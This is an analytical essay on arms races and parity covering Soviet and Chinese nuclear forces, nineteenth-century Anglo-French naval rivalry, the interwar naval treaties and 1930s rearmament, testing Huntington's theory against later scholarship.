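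The Soviet documents contain evidence for both sides of this argument. Soviet planners in 1979 expected to lose more than three-quarters of their ICBMs in an American first strike, and the number likely to survive fell further as American missiles improved. This conflicts with the comfortable stalemate described in the theory. But more than 200 of the surviving missiles would have been MIRVed, with at least four warheads each. Even without bombers and submarines, the Soviet reply would have been at least 800 warheads, four times the number given in the 1958 study as enough to destroy a large country.

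So parity probably added little to either side's protection from a deliberate all-out attack. It is harder to tell whether it affected lesser disputes, in which leaders might be influenced by who seemed to be ahead. American officials in the 1970s feared that the Soviet Union would gain leverage in peacetime and in crises. Podvig doubts that a theoretical advantage in ICBMs could have produced real political gains, because the outcome of an attack would have been so uncertain. I know of no crisis that settles the matter, and even a mistaken belief in an advantage can have effects. The American fear of the window of vulnerability was mistaken, but it helped to bring about the MX missile, the Trident II missile and the Strategic Defense Initiative.

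### Why China kept a small force

China decided to build nuclear weapons in 1955 and tested its first in 1964. In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, Fravel and Medeiros (2010) try to explain why, for more than three decades afterwards, China accepted the risk that a first strike by the United States or the Soviet Union could disarm it. At first China lacked the expertise and money for a larger force, but it still did not build one after the early 1980s, when it had more of both. Fravel and Medeiros therefore emphasise the beliefs of China's leaders. They call the strategy *assured retaliation*, in which a state keeps only as many weapons as it needs to threaten its opponent with a credible second strike.

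Mao Zedong and his premier, Zhou Enlai, saw nuclear weapons mainly as protection against superpower blackmail. Zhou said in 1957 that the force "should not be large", and in 1958 Mao told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. Both remarks are from *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), an article based on Chinese-language sources. On this view, being able to land a few warheads would protect China from blackmail as well as having thousands.

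Zhang adds that China always sized its force against a particular enemy. In 1965, when it was on bad terms with both superpowers, it approved four types of missile. The shortest-ranged could reach the Soviet Far East and American bases in South Korea and Taiwan, and the longest could reach the continental United States. After border clashes in 1969, the Soviet Union became the main threat and China directed its programme there. Once China's leaders judged in the 1980s that they could strike back at Soviet cities, they stopped enlarging the force and stopped making plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials used in warheads.

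That force could do almost nothing to the United States, which by then was nearly an ally, so it was sufficient against only one opponent. Even in 2019, only a minority of China's roughly 290 warheads were on missiles with enough range to hit the American mainland.

### The expansion in numbers

Since 2020 China has built about 320 ICBM silos in three desert fields. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts China's stockpile at about 620 warheads. The US Defense Department's annual report to Congress gives separate figures, and its estimates and projections have changed.

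| Year of report | Estimated Chinese warheads | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 700 by 2027, perhaps 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | over 400 | about 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | over 500 | over 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | over 600 | over 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | low 600s | over 1,000 by 2030 |

The Pentagon has not repeated its figure of 1,500 since 2022, and it noted in its latest report that production had slowed. In the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) also find a slower pace, estimating in *World nuclear forces* that China had about 600 warheads in January 2025 and 620 a year later. To reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 76 a year, nearly four times as many. American defence intelligence still expects roughly that increase. In April 2026 its director told Congress that China would add about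 400 warheads in five years and might have 700 ICBMs by 2035, up from about 400, the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN (2026) reported.

All these figures are uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's estimate only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, and nobody outside China knows how many of the silos are armed. Earlier forecasts were also poor. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected China to have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it expected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's count that year was in the low 200s. Outside scholars underestimated China's buildup. In 2015 the Belfer Center's *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation* predicted a modest expansion, but the arsenal has since more than doubled.

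China still has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* puts the American military stockpile at about 3,700 warheads and the Russian one at about 4,400. China has 17 per cent of the American number. It would have 27 per cent with 1,000 warheads and 41 per cent with 1,500, still a smaller share than Germany or Japan sought at sea. The United States and Russia each keep about 1,800 warheads ready for use on missiles or at bomber bases. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, and SIPRI thinks it may have deployed about 34.

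The comparison looks very different for launchers, because by SIPRI's count China already has more land-based ICBM launchers than either the United States or Russia. The number of Soviet launchers also levelled off before the number of warheads multiplied. China has MIRVs on some missiles but apparently not on those in the new silos. Filling 320 silos would take 320 warheads with one on each missile, or 960 with three.

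### What China wants the new force for

China's government denies that its goal has changed. In a November 2025 white paper it repeated that it keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security". It has also promised never to compete with other countries over nuclear spending or numbers of nuclear weapons (quoted in The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World*). Huntington distrusted absolute language of this kind, and there is some reason to distrust it here. "Minimum" could mean 200 warheads or 2,000, depending on what security requires, and the government has barely acknowledged the silo fields.

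Zhang nevertheless thinks the official account is largely right. After 2011 China's leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and they set the scale of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16. They feared that accurate American weapons could destroy most of their missiles on the ground and that missile defences could stop the rest. This worry is old. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) notes that Chinese experts had long agreed that the force needed gradual modernisation, but that earlier leaders had other priorities and saw no immediate threat.

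The silos make some sense on this reading, though they are easy to find. To be confident of destroying 320 silos, an American planner might aim two warheads at each. That would take 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has ready, whether or not the silos held missiles. China is also building an early-warning system that would let it fire before the silos were hit. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), a paper from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, finds that China's doctrine and operations still seem to follow its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

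Others think the main purpose is political. Lee and Lee (2025) argue in *Implications of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Modernization for the United States* that Beijing mainly wants the psychological effect of rapid growth, which could make the United States and its allies less willing to resist, rather than the ability to win a nuclear exchange. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises the nuclear expert Tong Zhao's view that Chinese leaders believed their apparent weakness invited American assertiveness, and wanted to undermine the United States' confidence in its dominance. In December 2012, Xi told the commanders of the missile force that it was a "pillar of our status as a great power", according to an internal summary of the speech quoted by The Japan Times (2024). This is the best private evidence for the political reading, but in the same speech Xi told them to prepare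 for intervention by "a powerful enemy", which supports Zhang's view.

Several American officials have gone further and suggested that China wants to match the United States, or even surpass it in some areas. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the expansion will lead to parity, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile. Asked about this in 2021, the deputy commander of US Strategic Command answered that the comparison was not "purely a numbers game" and that readiness and deployment mattered too. That is a reasonable point about military power, but if China could reach parity without matching American warhead numbers, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the officials' claim.

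On present evidence, the best explanation for the start of China's build-up is fear that its nuclear forces would not survive an attack, and political ambition probably explains some of the build-up's size. China's production of fissile material could help to distinguish the two motives. China has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, according to Kristensen and colleagues, though Zhang considers this less of a constraint than many assume. Large-scale plutonium production for weapons would suggest a goal well above 1,000. Otherwise, like American analysts of the Soviet Union in 1976, outsiders have good photographs of the silos but no access to the plans. Zhao notes that many senior Chinese officials do not know the plans either.

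### No limits on any of the three

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, so no treaty now caps any of the three largest arsenals. The two governments have also stopped exchanging the declarations that let outsiders check their numbers.

Donald Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way to communicate in a crisis. China still says the United States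 and Russia must make large cuts first, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Russia wants any new treaty to cover Britain and France.

China's refusal is consistent with each reading of its aims. A state that feared for the survival of its small force would not want to freeze it at 620 warheads while its rival had 3,700, and neither would a state that hoped to catch up. Churchill's proposal for a pause in shipbuilding before 1914 failed for the same reason.

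### How "enough" can grow

A sufficiency goal sets only the number of weapons that must reach their targets. In the earlier example, a state that needed ten to get through had to have fifty when its attacker could destroy 80 per cent of them first. If the attacker could destroy 95 per cent and intercept half of the rest, the state would need 400. Its neighbours would see an arsenal eight times larger but not the unchanged goal behind it. Zhang describes China this way, which implies that the final size of the Chinese force depends heavily on which missile defences and accurate weapons the United States chooses to build.

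A change of enemy can have the same effect. A force that China had built to reach Soviet cities turned out to be of little use against American ones. The goal may also become more ambitious. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) points to China's declared aim of a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system" and questions whether Beijing still wants only a stable nuclear relationship with the United States. Soviet leaders, too, wanted to limit American freedom of action in Europe as well as prevent an attack, and it is much harder to say how many warheads the first goal requires.

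This kind of growth can still end. Around 1970, Soviet planners settled on a target range for the number of ICBM warheads, and they reached it and stayed there until the retreat of 1985–91. That level was very high, though, and the United States didn't recognise at the time that it was a plateau. China may also have a target number in mind, but it has not published one, and if the number depends on American defences, Chinese planners may not have settled on one themselves.

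## How the leader's reply and new weapons decide what the challenger gets

What a challenger gets depends on how its rival responds as well as on its own target. The size of China's arsenal may depend on the defences the United States builds, and Germany's naval plan failed before 1914 because Britain found allies and built more ships. Huntington listed four ways a leader can reply. It can seek allies or another diplomatic counterweight, build more weapons at once, attack before the challenger catches up, or do nothing until late. He thought that diplomacy and prompt building kept peace possible, while a preventive attack or a long delay made war "virtually inevitable". A preventive attack is itself the start of a war, so only the claim about delay needs testing.

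Governments often combine these replies. Britain met the French challenge of the 1840s only by building ships, but when France and Russia challenged it together at the end of the century, it built more ships and also sounded out Germany about an alliance, without success.

### Building more: France and Britain, 1840–66

The Anglo-French race began with a quarrel over Syria in 1840, and disputes over Tahiti and Spain soon followed. France recruited more seamen and planned large extensions to its dockyards, especially at Toulon. Even Richard Cobden, a British politician who campaigned against military spending, thought France seemed to be making a serious effort to rival Britain at sea. In 1846 the French parliament approved a steam fleet. According to *To Arms Control or Not* (2010), which compares this race with the Soviet-American one, Britain responded by converting sailing ships to steam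 so quickly that it outpaced the French programme.

The rivalry eased when King Louis Philippe fell in 1848, but Napoleon III soon revived it. In 1850 France launched the *Napoléon*, a propeller-driven ship with 92 guns, and Britain had nothing to match it until the *Agamemnon* two years later. After the two countries fought as allies in the Crimean War, France returned to building steamships. The table uses Huntington's figures.

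| Date | Type of ship | France | Britain | French strength as a share of British |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Sailing ships of the line | 45 | 73 | 62% |
| 1858 | Sailing ships of the line | 10 | 35 | 29% |
| 1858 | Steam ships of the line | 29 | 29 | 100% |
| 1861 | Steam ships of the line, afloat | 35 | 53 | 66% |
| May 1861 | Ironclads, built or building | 15 | 7 | 214% |
| February 1863 | Ironclads ready for action | 4 | 4 | 100% |
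| 1866 | Ironclads | 13 | 19 | 68% |

France achieved parity with Britain in steam ships of the line without raising its total relative to Britain's. In 1858, counting steam and sail together, France had 39 ships of the line and Britain had 64. The French total was 61 per cent of the British one, about the same ratio as for sailing ships six years earlier. But three-quarters of the French ships had engines, compared with fewer than half of the British ones. Once navies judged that only steamships counted in battle, much of Britain's numerical lead lost its military value.

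Britain recovered its lead in steamships within three years, and by 1861 it had fourteen more under construction, while France had two. By then France had moved on to ironclads. It had stopped laying down wooden ships of the line in 1856, and it launched its first ironclad in November 1859, thirteen months before Britain did. In the autumn of 1860 France began a programme to build ten more. The British heard of this in February 1861 and ordered nine ironclads, but that year the Admiralty also made its largest request ever for timber.

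This is odd, because France had about twice as much timber in its dockyards as Britain and was weaker in coal and iron, so each navy was relying on the material it was short of. Huntington credits the French lead to Dupuy de Lôme, the director of naval construction, and to Napoleon III's support. The British navy was slow partly because its traditional rule was never to introduce anything that would make its own ships obsolete, but to be ready with an emergency programme if another navy did. This protected the existing fleet for as long as possible, but it led to some anxious years.

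A challenger that starts first on a new type of ship gains only a temporary advantage if the leader can build faster. Suppose the leader can build six ships a year and the challenger four, and the challenger starts two years earlier. After two years the challenger has eight ships and the leader none. The leader draws level at 24 each after six years and is ahead by 60 to 48 after twelve. If both keep building, the challenger's fleet falls towards two-thirds the size of the leader's, the ratio of their yearly output. These numbers are invented, but the race in ironclads between France and Britain was similar. France had parity or better from 1860 to 1865, and then Britain's larger industry put it ahead.

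By 1866 Britain was ahead again, with more ironclads and heavier guns, and France had fewer ironclads than it had built or begun by 1861. France also had a new worry on land. David Stevenson, in the volume edited by Mahnken and colleagues, notes that France turned back to its army in 1866, when Prussia defeated Austria. The old ratio between the navies lasted almost twenty more years.

### Do new weapons lead to parity?

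Huntington argued from cases like this that a state rarely loses a lead in numbers but always loses a technical lead. He compared a race in numbers to a marathon, in which a state that falls well behind almost never catches up, and a race in new weapons to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. A race in numbers should therefore tend to produce a winner, and a race in new weapons should tend towards parity, whatever ratio the two governments want.

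He thought rivals usually make new weapons at about the same time. Before the First World War, private arms firms sold to any government that would pay, so the great powers had similar weapons. Later, governments did the research in secret, but separate laboratories working on the same problem tended to reach the same answer. Turning a design into a large stock of weapons also took years, and in that time the secret would leak. His main evidence was the nuclear race, in which the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States and, by his count, a hydrogen bomb only ten months after.

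The second lag is misleadingly short. The United States tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb, the design behind most modern nuclear weapons, in November 1952. The Soviet test of August 1953 used a different and much less powerful design, and the Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb until November 1955. The like-for-like lag was therefore three years, not much shorter than the first lag of four years.

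The United States also repeatedly developed new weapons first. *To Arms Control or Not* lists atomic and fusion bombs, battlefield nuclear weapons, long-range jet bombers, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and accurate multiple warheads as American firsts. The Soviet Union pioneered large rockets and long-range ballistic missiles but otherwise mostly imitated. If the two countries had started level on each new weapon, we would expect the firsts to be more evenly split.

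Huntington's view of how long a lead lasts holds up better. The American lead in multiple warheads lasted only four years before the Soviet Union began to deploy its own, eventually in greater numbers on land. The editors of the 1987 reprint thought that a government following the old British rule would have foreseen this and held back. But the rough parity of the 1970s owed at least as much to numbers, because the United States had limited its missiles and bombers in the early 1960s to improve its warheads, while the Soviet Union kept adding launchers until it had more.

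The Anglo-French race fits the rule less well. Ship design went through two revolutions within a decade, yet the race ended in a clear British victory at almost exactly the old ratio. Huntington could answer that France would have stayed level had it produced a third revolution. That is possible, but parity would then depend on how often the weaker side innovates first, and nothing guarantees that it will.

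In the shipyard example, if both sides start on the new type together, the challenger has two-thirds of the leader's fleet from the start and never reaches parity. If the leader starts two years earlier, the challenger has only eight ships to the leader's 24 after four years. A new weapon cancels the advantage of a large old stock but not that of larger shipyards or more laboratories. Whether it brings parity depends on who moves first and how soon the next new weapon arrives.

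Huntington himself advised leaders to move first. He thought Britain was right to build the Dreadnought and the United States was right to develop the hydrogen bomb after its debate of 1949–50. In both cases someone would have built the weapon anyway, and waiting would have given the leader's rival a head start. The advice is sensible, but it works only because a leader that innovates first can keep its lead, whereas under the parity rule it should tend to lose it.

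Japan later tried the French method on a larger scale. Once it had decided to leave the naval treaties, its navy designed the *Yamato* class of battleships, which displaced 70,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, while British and American intelligence expected ships of 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns. Joseph Maiolo, in the volume edited by Mahnken and colleagues, writes that Japanese planners hoped to leap in one "bound" from inferiority to absolute superiority. Japan began building the first two ships in November 1937 and March 1938, but it had picked the wrong weapon, because aircraft carriers decided the battles of the Pacific War.

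Huntington also claimed that qualitative races are less likely to end in war. A race in numbers takes a growing share of a nation's money and men, and governments stir up hostility to justify the sacrifice. A race in new weapons mainly replaces old forces with new ones, so it can go on without such pressure. Stevenson tested this on three land races in which France, alone or with allies, challenged German military superiority, and found mixed support. The race of 1866–70 depended most on new technology and the race of 1910–14 depended least, and both ended in war. The race of 1887–93, which was in between in its reliance on new technology, ended peacefully.

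### Allies and agreements: Argentina and Chile

That peaceful race also shows how an ally can help a challenger. Germany responded to each French army increase with its own. By the early 1890s France, which had a low birth rate, had reached the limit of the money and conscripts its politicians could ask for. It compensated with an alliance and a military convention with Russia. Neither side then saw a good prospect of winning a war, and Germany turned to its navy.

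Agreements with the rival are rarer. Britain and France never negotiated limits on their fleets between 1840 and 1866, whereas the Soviet Union and the United States held arms control talks for decades. *To Arms Control or Not* tests three possible reasons for the difference: whether the rivals could compare their forces, how good their intelligence was, and whether the arms race was tied to their wider relations. It finds that only the last explains it. Britain and France fought on the same side in the Crimea and later negotiated a trade agreement while their navies competed, so they had little need to settle the naval question to get along. Two cases cannot prove this, but the treaty between Argentina and Chile fits it well.

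Chile's victory over Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific brought it into rivalry with a growing and prosperous Argentina. The two disagreed about their border in the Andes and about which of them would dominate the continent, and after 1892 both steadily enlarged their armies and navies. Their presidents agreed in 1899 to restrict further spending, but the border dispute resumed two years later and both countries prepared for war. In August 1901 the Chilean president told the American minister that the burden was "beyond her capacity" and that Chile must either use its weapons or cut them as far as its dignity and safety allowed.

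In 1902 the two governments signed the *Pactos de Mayo*, which limited their navies and sent the remaining border questions to arbitration. Huntington adds that each side implicitly accepted the other's sphere of influence, with Argentina staying out of the politics of the Pacific coast and Chile out of the disputes around the River Plate. The naval limits probably lasted because they came with a settlement of the disputes behind the naval buildup.

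Both states were also short of money. Huntington thought that cost leads to agreement only when it burdens both rivals about equally, because a government that can afford to continue has no reason to relieve a poorer rival. In 1898 Russia, which was in financial trouble, proposed an international conference on limiting arms, and Germany opposed the limits. A German delegate told the conference that his people were not "crushed beneath the weight of expenditures and taxes". If Chile alone had been short of money in 1901, Argentina might well have opposed limits too.

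### Washington and London: parity by treaty

The United States gained parity with Britain's navy, the world's strongest, by negotiating at a conference. Its Navy Act of 1916 and the additions of 1917 called for ten battleships and six battle cruisers, which would have given it a larger and more modern fleet than Britain's. By November 1921 it had laid down fifteen new capital ships. Japan had begun or ordered fourteen and Britain eight, many of them far larger than any ship then afloat.

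The American, Japanese and British governments did not really want to finish their naval building plans. President Woodrow Wilson had accepted parity with Britain as the US Navy's goal in 1919, but according to Maiolo he regarded the building plans mainly as bargaining chips. Japan was spending 31.6 per cent of its national budget on naval arms. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, expected a race with the United States to end in "bankruptcy or war", and the Admiralty calculated that Britain could not stay ahead.

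Wilson's successor, Warren Harding, wanted lower taxes and a success abroad. He invited the naval powers to Washington. On the opening day his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates by proposing that they stop work on new ships and scrap many old ones. The resulting treaty of February 1922 set the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with 1.75 each for France and Italy. It also stopped most new construction of capital ships for ten years. Like the South American pacts, it came with a political settlement, which ended the alliance between Britain and Japan and addressed rivalries over China.

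Britain and Japan were responding less to the American fleet than to America's capacity to build more ships. They judged that the American public did not much want a huge navy, and that the worst thing they could do was provoke it into building one. This is why Japan's navy minister could accept 60 per cent of American strength when his experts wanted 70, and why the United States got parity so easily. The American demand for parity is one of the goals missing from Huntington's list, and it supports his rule.

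Formal parity left Britain with advantages at sea. It gave up old ships while the other two gave up new ones, and it kept its worldwide bases and a large merchant fleet that it could arm in wartime. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the rivals competed to build them. By the spring of 1926 Britain had built or begun nine of the largest type allowed and Japan eight, while the United States had not started one. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed because the United States wanted 25 heavy and 20 light cruisers for each navy, while Britain wanted to limit only the heavy ones. The United States then authorised fifteen more cruisers for 1929–31.

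Two new leaders, Herbert Hoover and Ramsay MacDonald, settled the matter over the objections of their admirals. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, Britain accepted parity with the United States in cruisers and destroyers too, and Japan got about 70 per cent of the American total in those classes. Yet the United States did not commit to building up to its treaty limits until 1934. For twelve years it had been entitled to a larger fleet than it had, which suggests that it cared more about being recognised as Britain's equal than about having as many ships.

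Many Japanese officers objected to the Washington ratio mainly because of the status it gave Japan. Opponents of the ratio gained control of the navy after the Depression and the army's conquest of Manchuria, during a period of nationalist violence that included the prime minister's murder. From 1934 Japan demanded a common upper limit for the three largest navies, within which each could build what it liked. Britain and the United States refused, and Japan left the 1935–36 naval conference and the treaty system.

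### When stronger states accept equal limits

Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, looked for the conditions in which the stronger side gives up some of its lead. A chapter written with Jordan Becker covers 29 agreements on non-nuclear forces between 1919 and 2015, including some, such as the Washington treaty, that reached beyond Europe. Twenty-two kept the existing balance. In the other seven, the stronger side gave up some or all of its lead, and it accepted parity in only three. These were the Washington treaty, the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

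The chapter proposes three conditions for the stronger state to make concessions: it is short of resources, it expects the wider world to stay peaceful, and it thinks the present military balance is dangerous. All four agreements that met all three reduced the stronger state's lead. A shortage of resources seems to matter most. By the chapter's coding, the stronger state made concessions in five of the nine cases where it was short of resources, but in only two of the other twenty.

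The complete theory adds less than this suggests, because its predictions fail in six of the 29 cases, and always predicting no change would fail in seven. Some of the coding is also debatable. The chapter counts the London treaty of 1930 as leaving the balance unchanged, although Britain gave up a lead in modern cruisers. The most useful result is probably that a challenger rarely obtains parity by negotiation.

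The terms of a proposal often show who expects to gain from it. For years the Soviet Union offered equal reductions of forces in Europe, while the West wanted equal totals. Equal reductions favor the larger side. If one side has 100 tanks and the other has 60, and each gives up 20, the larger side's advantage grows from 1.67 to 1 to 2 to 1. Moscow accepted equal totals only in 1990, when it was short of money and its alliance was falling apart. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes treaties that states pursue for disarmament, for stability and for advantage, and cites the ratio imposed on Japan as an example of advantage. The treaty that set this ratio also served stability, because it froze Pacific bases and so made an attack harder for everyone.

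Some analysts doubt that agreements restrain a hostile rival. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that authoritarian governments ignore treaties when they become inconvenient, while the United States keeps to them. Events in the 1930s partly support this. Germany and Italy broke the tonnage limits, and in 1937 the Soviet Union agreed to British rules on warship design mainly to obtain British naval technology. But the Washington limits on capital ships had held for over a decade, and Japan announced its withdrawal before it began building the *Yamato*.

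Maiolo also shows that an agreement can help the leader even when it does not make the rival friendlier. Britain's shipbuilding capacity fell by half between 1929 and 1935, and the Admiralty knew that until about 1941 its yards could replace old ships but not expand the fleet. Until then, it used treaties to slow other countries' shipbuilding. The Anglo-German agreement of June 1935 limited Germany to 35 per cent of British tonnage, but Britain valued it mostly because Germany promised to build ordinary types of ship instead of fast raiders designed to attack trade. For Germany, the modest ratio was a stage on the way to a bigger one, and Hitler denounced the agreement in April 1939, three months after giving priority to a much larger fleet meant to challenge Britain.

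### Striking first

Governments have talked about preventive attack far more often than they have carried it out. When France rebuilt its army after its defeat of 1871, German leaders considered a new war in 1875. Some people in Poland and France argued for attacking Germany when it began to rearm in the early 1930s, and a small group of Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a nuclear bomb. In each case the government decided not to attack.

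Japan acted in 1941 partly, as Huntington argued, to forestall the effects of the American two-ocean building programme. A law of July 1940 had authorised a 70 per cent increase in the US Navy's combat tonnage. Maiolo accepts that Japan felt it had to act then or never, but thinks its shrinking access to industrial resources mattered more than the naval balance. Both gave Japan a reason to act soon, so it is hard to say how much the American programme contributed.

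Stevenson thinks races are most dangerous when one side is about to overtake the other. In 1870 and 1914 German leaders acted to prevent this. But they did not attack in the 1880s, and as late as the spring of 1914 they were still considering peaceful ways to keep their advantage, such as new railways and fortresses. The United States pulled far ahead of the Soviet Union in the early 1960s without the two going to war. The prospect of being overtaken gives leaders a motive for war, but they usually need a crisis and some hope of winning before they act on it.

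### Replying late: the 1930s

A leader that waits to reply can become the challenger. By the time it reacts, its rival may already have parity or better, and the leader's hurried efforts to recover look like preparations for war. Huntington thought the rival would then be tempted to fight while its advantage lasted. His main examples are Britain and France, which he thought replied too late to German rearmament.

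Hitler came to power in 1933. In 1935 he openly introduced conscription and revealed an air force that the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden. The British government under Stanley Baldwin was reluctant to believe reports of the German air build-up. Britain and France began large rearmament programmes in 1935–36, but their spending rose slowly at first. The table shows each country's defence spending as a multiple of its 1933 level, calculated from figures in the volume edited by Mahnken and colleagues.

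| Year | Germany | Britain | France | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 1936 | 13.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 1937 | 14.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 1938 | 23.0 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| 1939 | 50.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 9.1 |

The German multiples are so high partly because Versailles had kept spending very low to begin with, and inflation affects every column. Still, the timing is clear, with Germany's big increase coming between 1933 and 1936, while French spending more than tripled in 1939 alone, a year that includes four months of war.

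Britain and France, with their empires, had more money, raw materials and people than Germany, so they expected to win a long war. They set out to convince Hitler that he could not win a short one, rather than match Germany weapon for weapon. France relied on the Maginot Line, a belt of frontier fortifications, and Britain relied first on bombers and then, from 1938, on fighters. This was a kind of sufficiency, and it depended on Hitler accepting that he would lose a long war and acting accordingly.

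According to History News Network, Hitler hoped that Britain and France would stand still while Germany gained military supremacy. By 1938 his advisers were telling him that Germany could achieve security but not supremacy, because its rivals had more resources in reserve. The Munich agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France let him take part of Czechoslovakia, led every major power to arm faster. In 1939 Hitler concluded that time was against him and attacked Poland, risking a general war.

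The late reply came too slowly to frighten Hitler in the mid-1930s, and once it sped up, it gave him a reason to hurry. Huntington's account describes this well, but that doesn't mean a prompt reply would have kept the peace. Evan Mawdsley, who wrote the chapter on land forces for Mahnken and colleagues, thinks the arms race mattered less as a cause of war in 1939 than in 1914, because Germany wanted a war of conquest and had built its weapons to fight one.

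The Soviet Union is the best test of whether arming early would have helped. It began building up its land forces sooner and faster than any other major power, and Germany invaded it anyway in June 1941. Mawdsley finds no sign that Hitler or his generals felt threatened by the Red Army or wanted to strike before it grew stronger. But he argues that the Soviet Union won the arms competition in the Far East, and that this deterred a war with Japan until August 1945, when the Soviet Union attacked.

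## Races that ended when one side withdrew

A race can also end without a war or a treaty, when one government decides that it cannot keep up or does not need to. The editors who reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987 listed four races as having "petered out", but the four did not all end the same way. In a withdrawal, only one side gives up its target, whereas in a mutual slackening both sides' forces stop growing at about the same time and neither side concedes. Sometimes an outside event, such as a war with a third country, destroys one side's forces before either government changes its mind.

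Outside events can also lead a side to leave a race, but this counts as withdrawal only if that side could have kept competing. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, France turned its attention to its army and stopped competing with Britain at sea, although its fleet was intact and it could have continued. Russia had no such choice in 1905, because Japan had just sunk most of its fleet.

The French case is therefore a clear withdrawal. The Anglo-German race also ended in withdrawal, though less obviously, because Germany finished close to the two-thirds ratio it had planned. By then it was laying down two capital ships a year to Britain's four. If both navies had kept up that pace for five more years and scrapped nothing, Germany's ten ships to Britain's sixteen would have become 20 to 36, or 56 per cent. The German government had in effect accepted that its fleet would fall behind.

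### France and Germany on land, to 1894

Huntington dates the race between France and Germany from 1874, but David Stevenson, in the volume edited by Mahnken and colleagues, finds that both sides moved fairly slowly until the mid-1880s. After its defeat in 1871, France conscripted more men, fortified its new frontier and improved the railways leading to it. By 1890 it could perhaps carry troops to the border as fast as Germany. The race sped up in 1886, when the new French war minister, General Georges Boulanger, raised the army's readiness and made speeches hinting at a war of revenge. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, used the French threat to justify a larger army, and eventually called an election on the issue.

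The French and German armies both adopted rifles that fired smokeless powder, but they competed mainly in numbers of trained men. Until 1889 only half of each year's French conscripts served the full five years. A new law cut the term to three years and made 70 per cent serve it, which would build up the trained reserve faster. Germany added 20,000 men in 1890. In 1893 it passed its largest increase yet, and cut service to two years to make the law more acceptable. Its peacetime army grew from 427,000 men in the mid-1880s to 557,000 after 1893, while its army budget doubled in seven years.

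France had reached its goal of equality before that last increase. In 1889 its peacetime army had 489,000 men and Germany's had 468,000. The German War Ministry wanted the 1893 law to expand the army by more than France could match, though the version that passed was less ambitious. If France had stayed at its 1889 level, it would have fallen to 88 per cent of German strength.

France had too few young men to keep pace with Germany, so it relied on its new alliance with Russia. Between 1883 and 1893 Russia raised its garrison in Poland, on Germany's eastern border, from 227,000 to 610,000 men. In 1889 the French and Russian armies together had about 1.4 million men in peacetime, compared with 970,000 in the armies of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy. Russia could not use all of its army in Europe, but France no longer needed an army as large as Germany's to feel reasonably safe.

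Germany slackened too, and its army hardly grew for the rest of the decade. As late as 1887, Helmuth von Moltke, who had led the Prussian army to victory in 1870, urged an attack on Russia, but Bismarck overruled him. By 1890 Moltke publicly doubted that Germany could still win a quick war against a great power. In 1897 Russia and Austria-Hungary agreed to leave the Balkans as they were, and the worst diplomatic crises moved to Africa and East Asia. The slackening was mutual, as neither France nor Germany had accepted permanent inferiority, and they began to race again in 1911.

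### Britain against France and Russia, to 1905

France and Russia had no known joint target, so it is hard to say exactly what they gave up. Britain's goal is clearer, because in 1901 Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, wrote of being "strong enough to beat France and Russia for certain". Britain had generally achieved this for twenty years.

Huntington thought that changes in the international scene ended the competition. Matthew Seligmann, writing in the same volume as Stevenson, argues that Britain had already won, and that its victory was "in no sense dependent" on Japan's defeat of Russia. He gives the evidence in an article, *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906*, published as *Britain's great security mirage* (2012), which draws on reports that British naval attachés sent from Paris and St Petersburg.

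The attachés described a French navy that changed direction with every new minister. A building programme of 1896 was in doubt by 1899. Jean de Lanessan, who then held the ministry for three years, had time to set out a six-year programme and expected to fight other battle fleets. In 1902 his successor, Camille Pelletan, decided to concentrate on cruisers and submarines and avoid fleet battles. He reversed many of Lanessan's orders and delayed the new battleships by years. This change of policy came nearly two years before Britain and France settled their colonial disputes, so the settlement cannot have caused it. France withdrew from the race in battleships, which Britain's two-power standard measured, but it kept preparing for a war against Britain, since cruisers and submarines could attack British trade.

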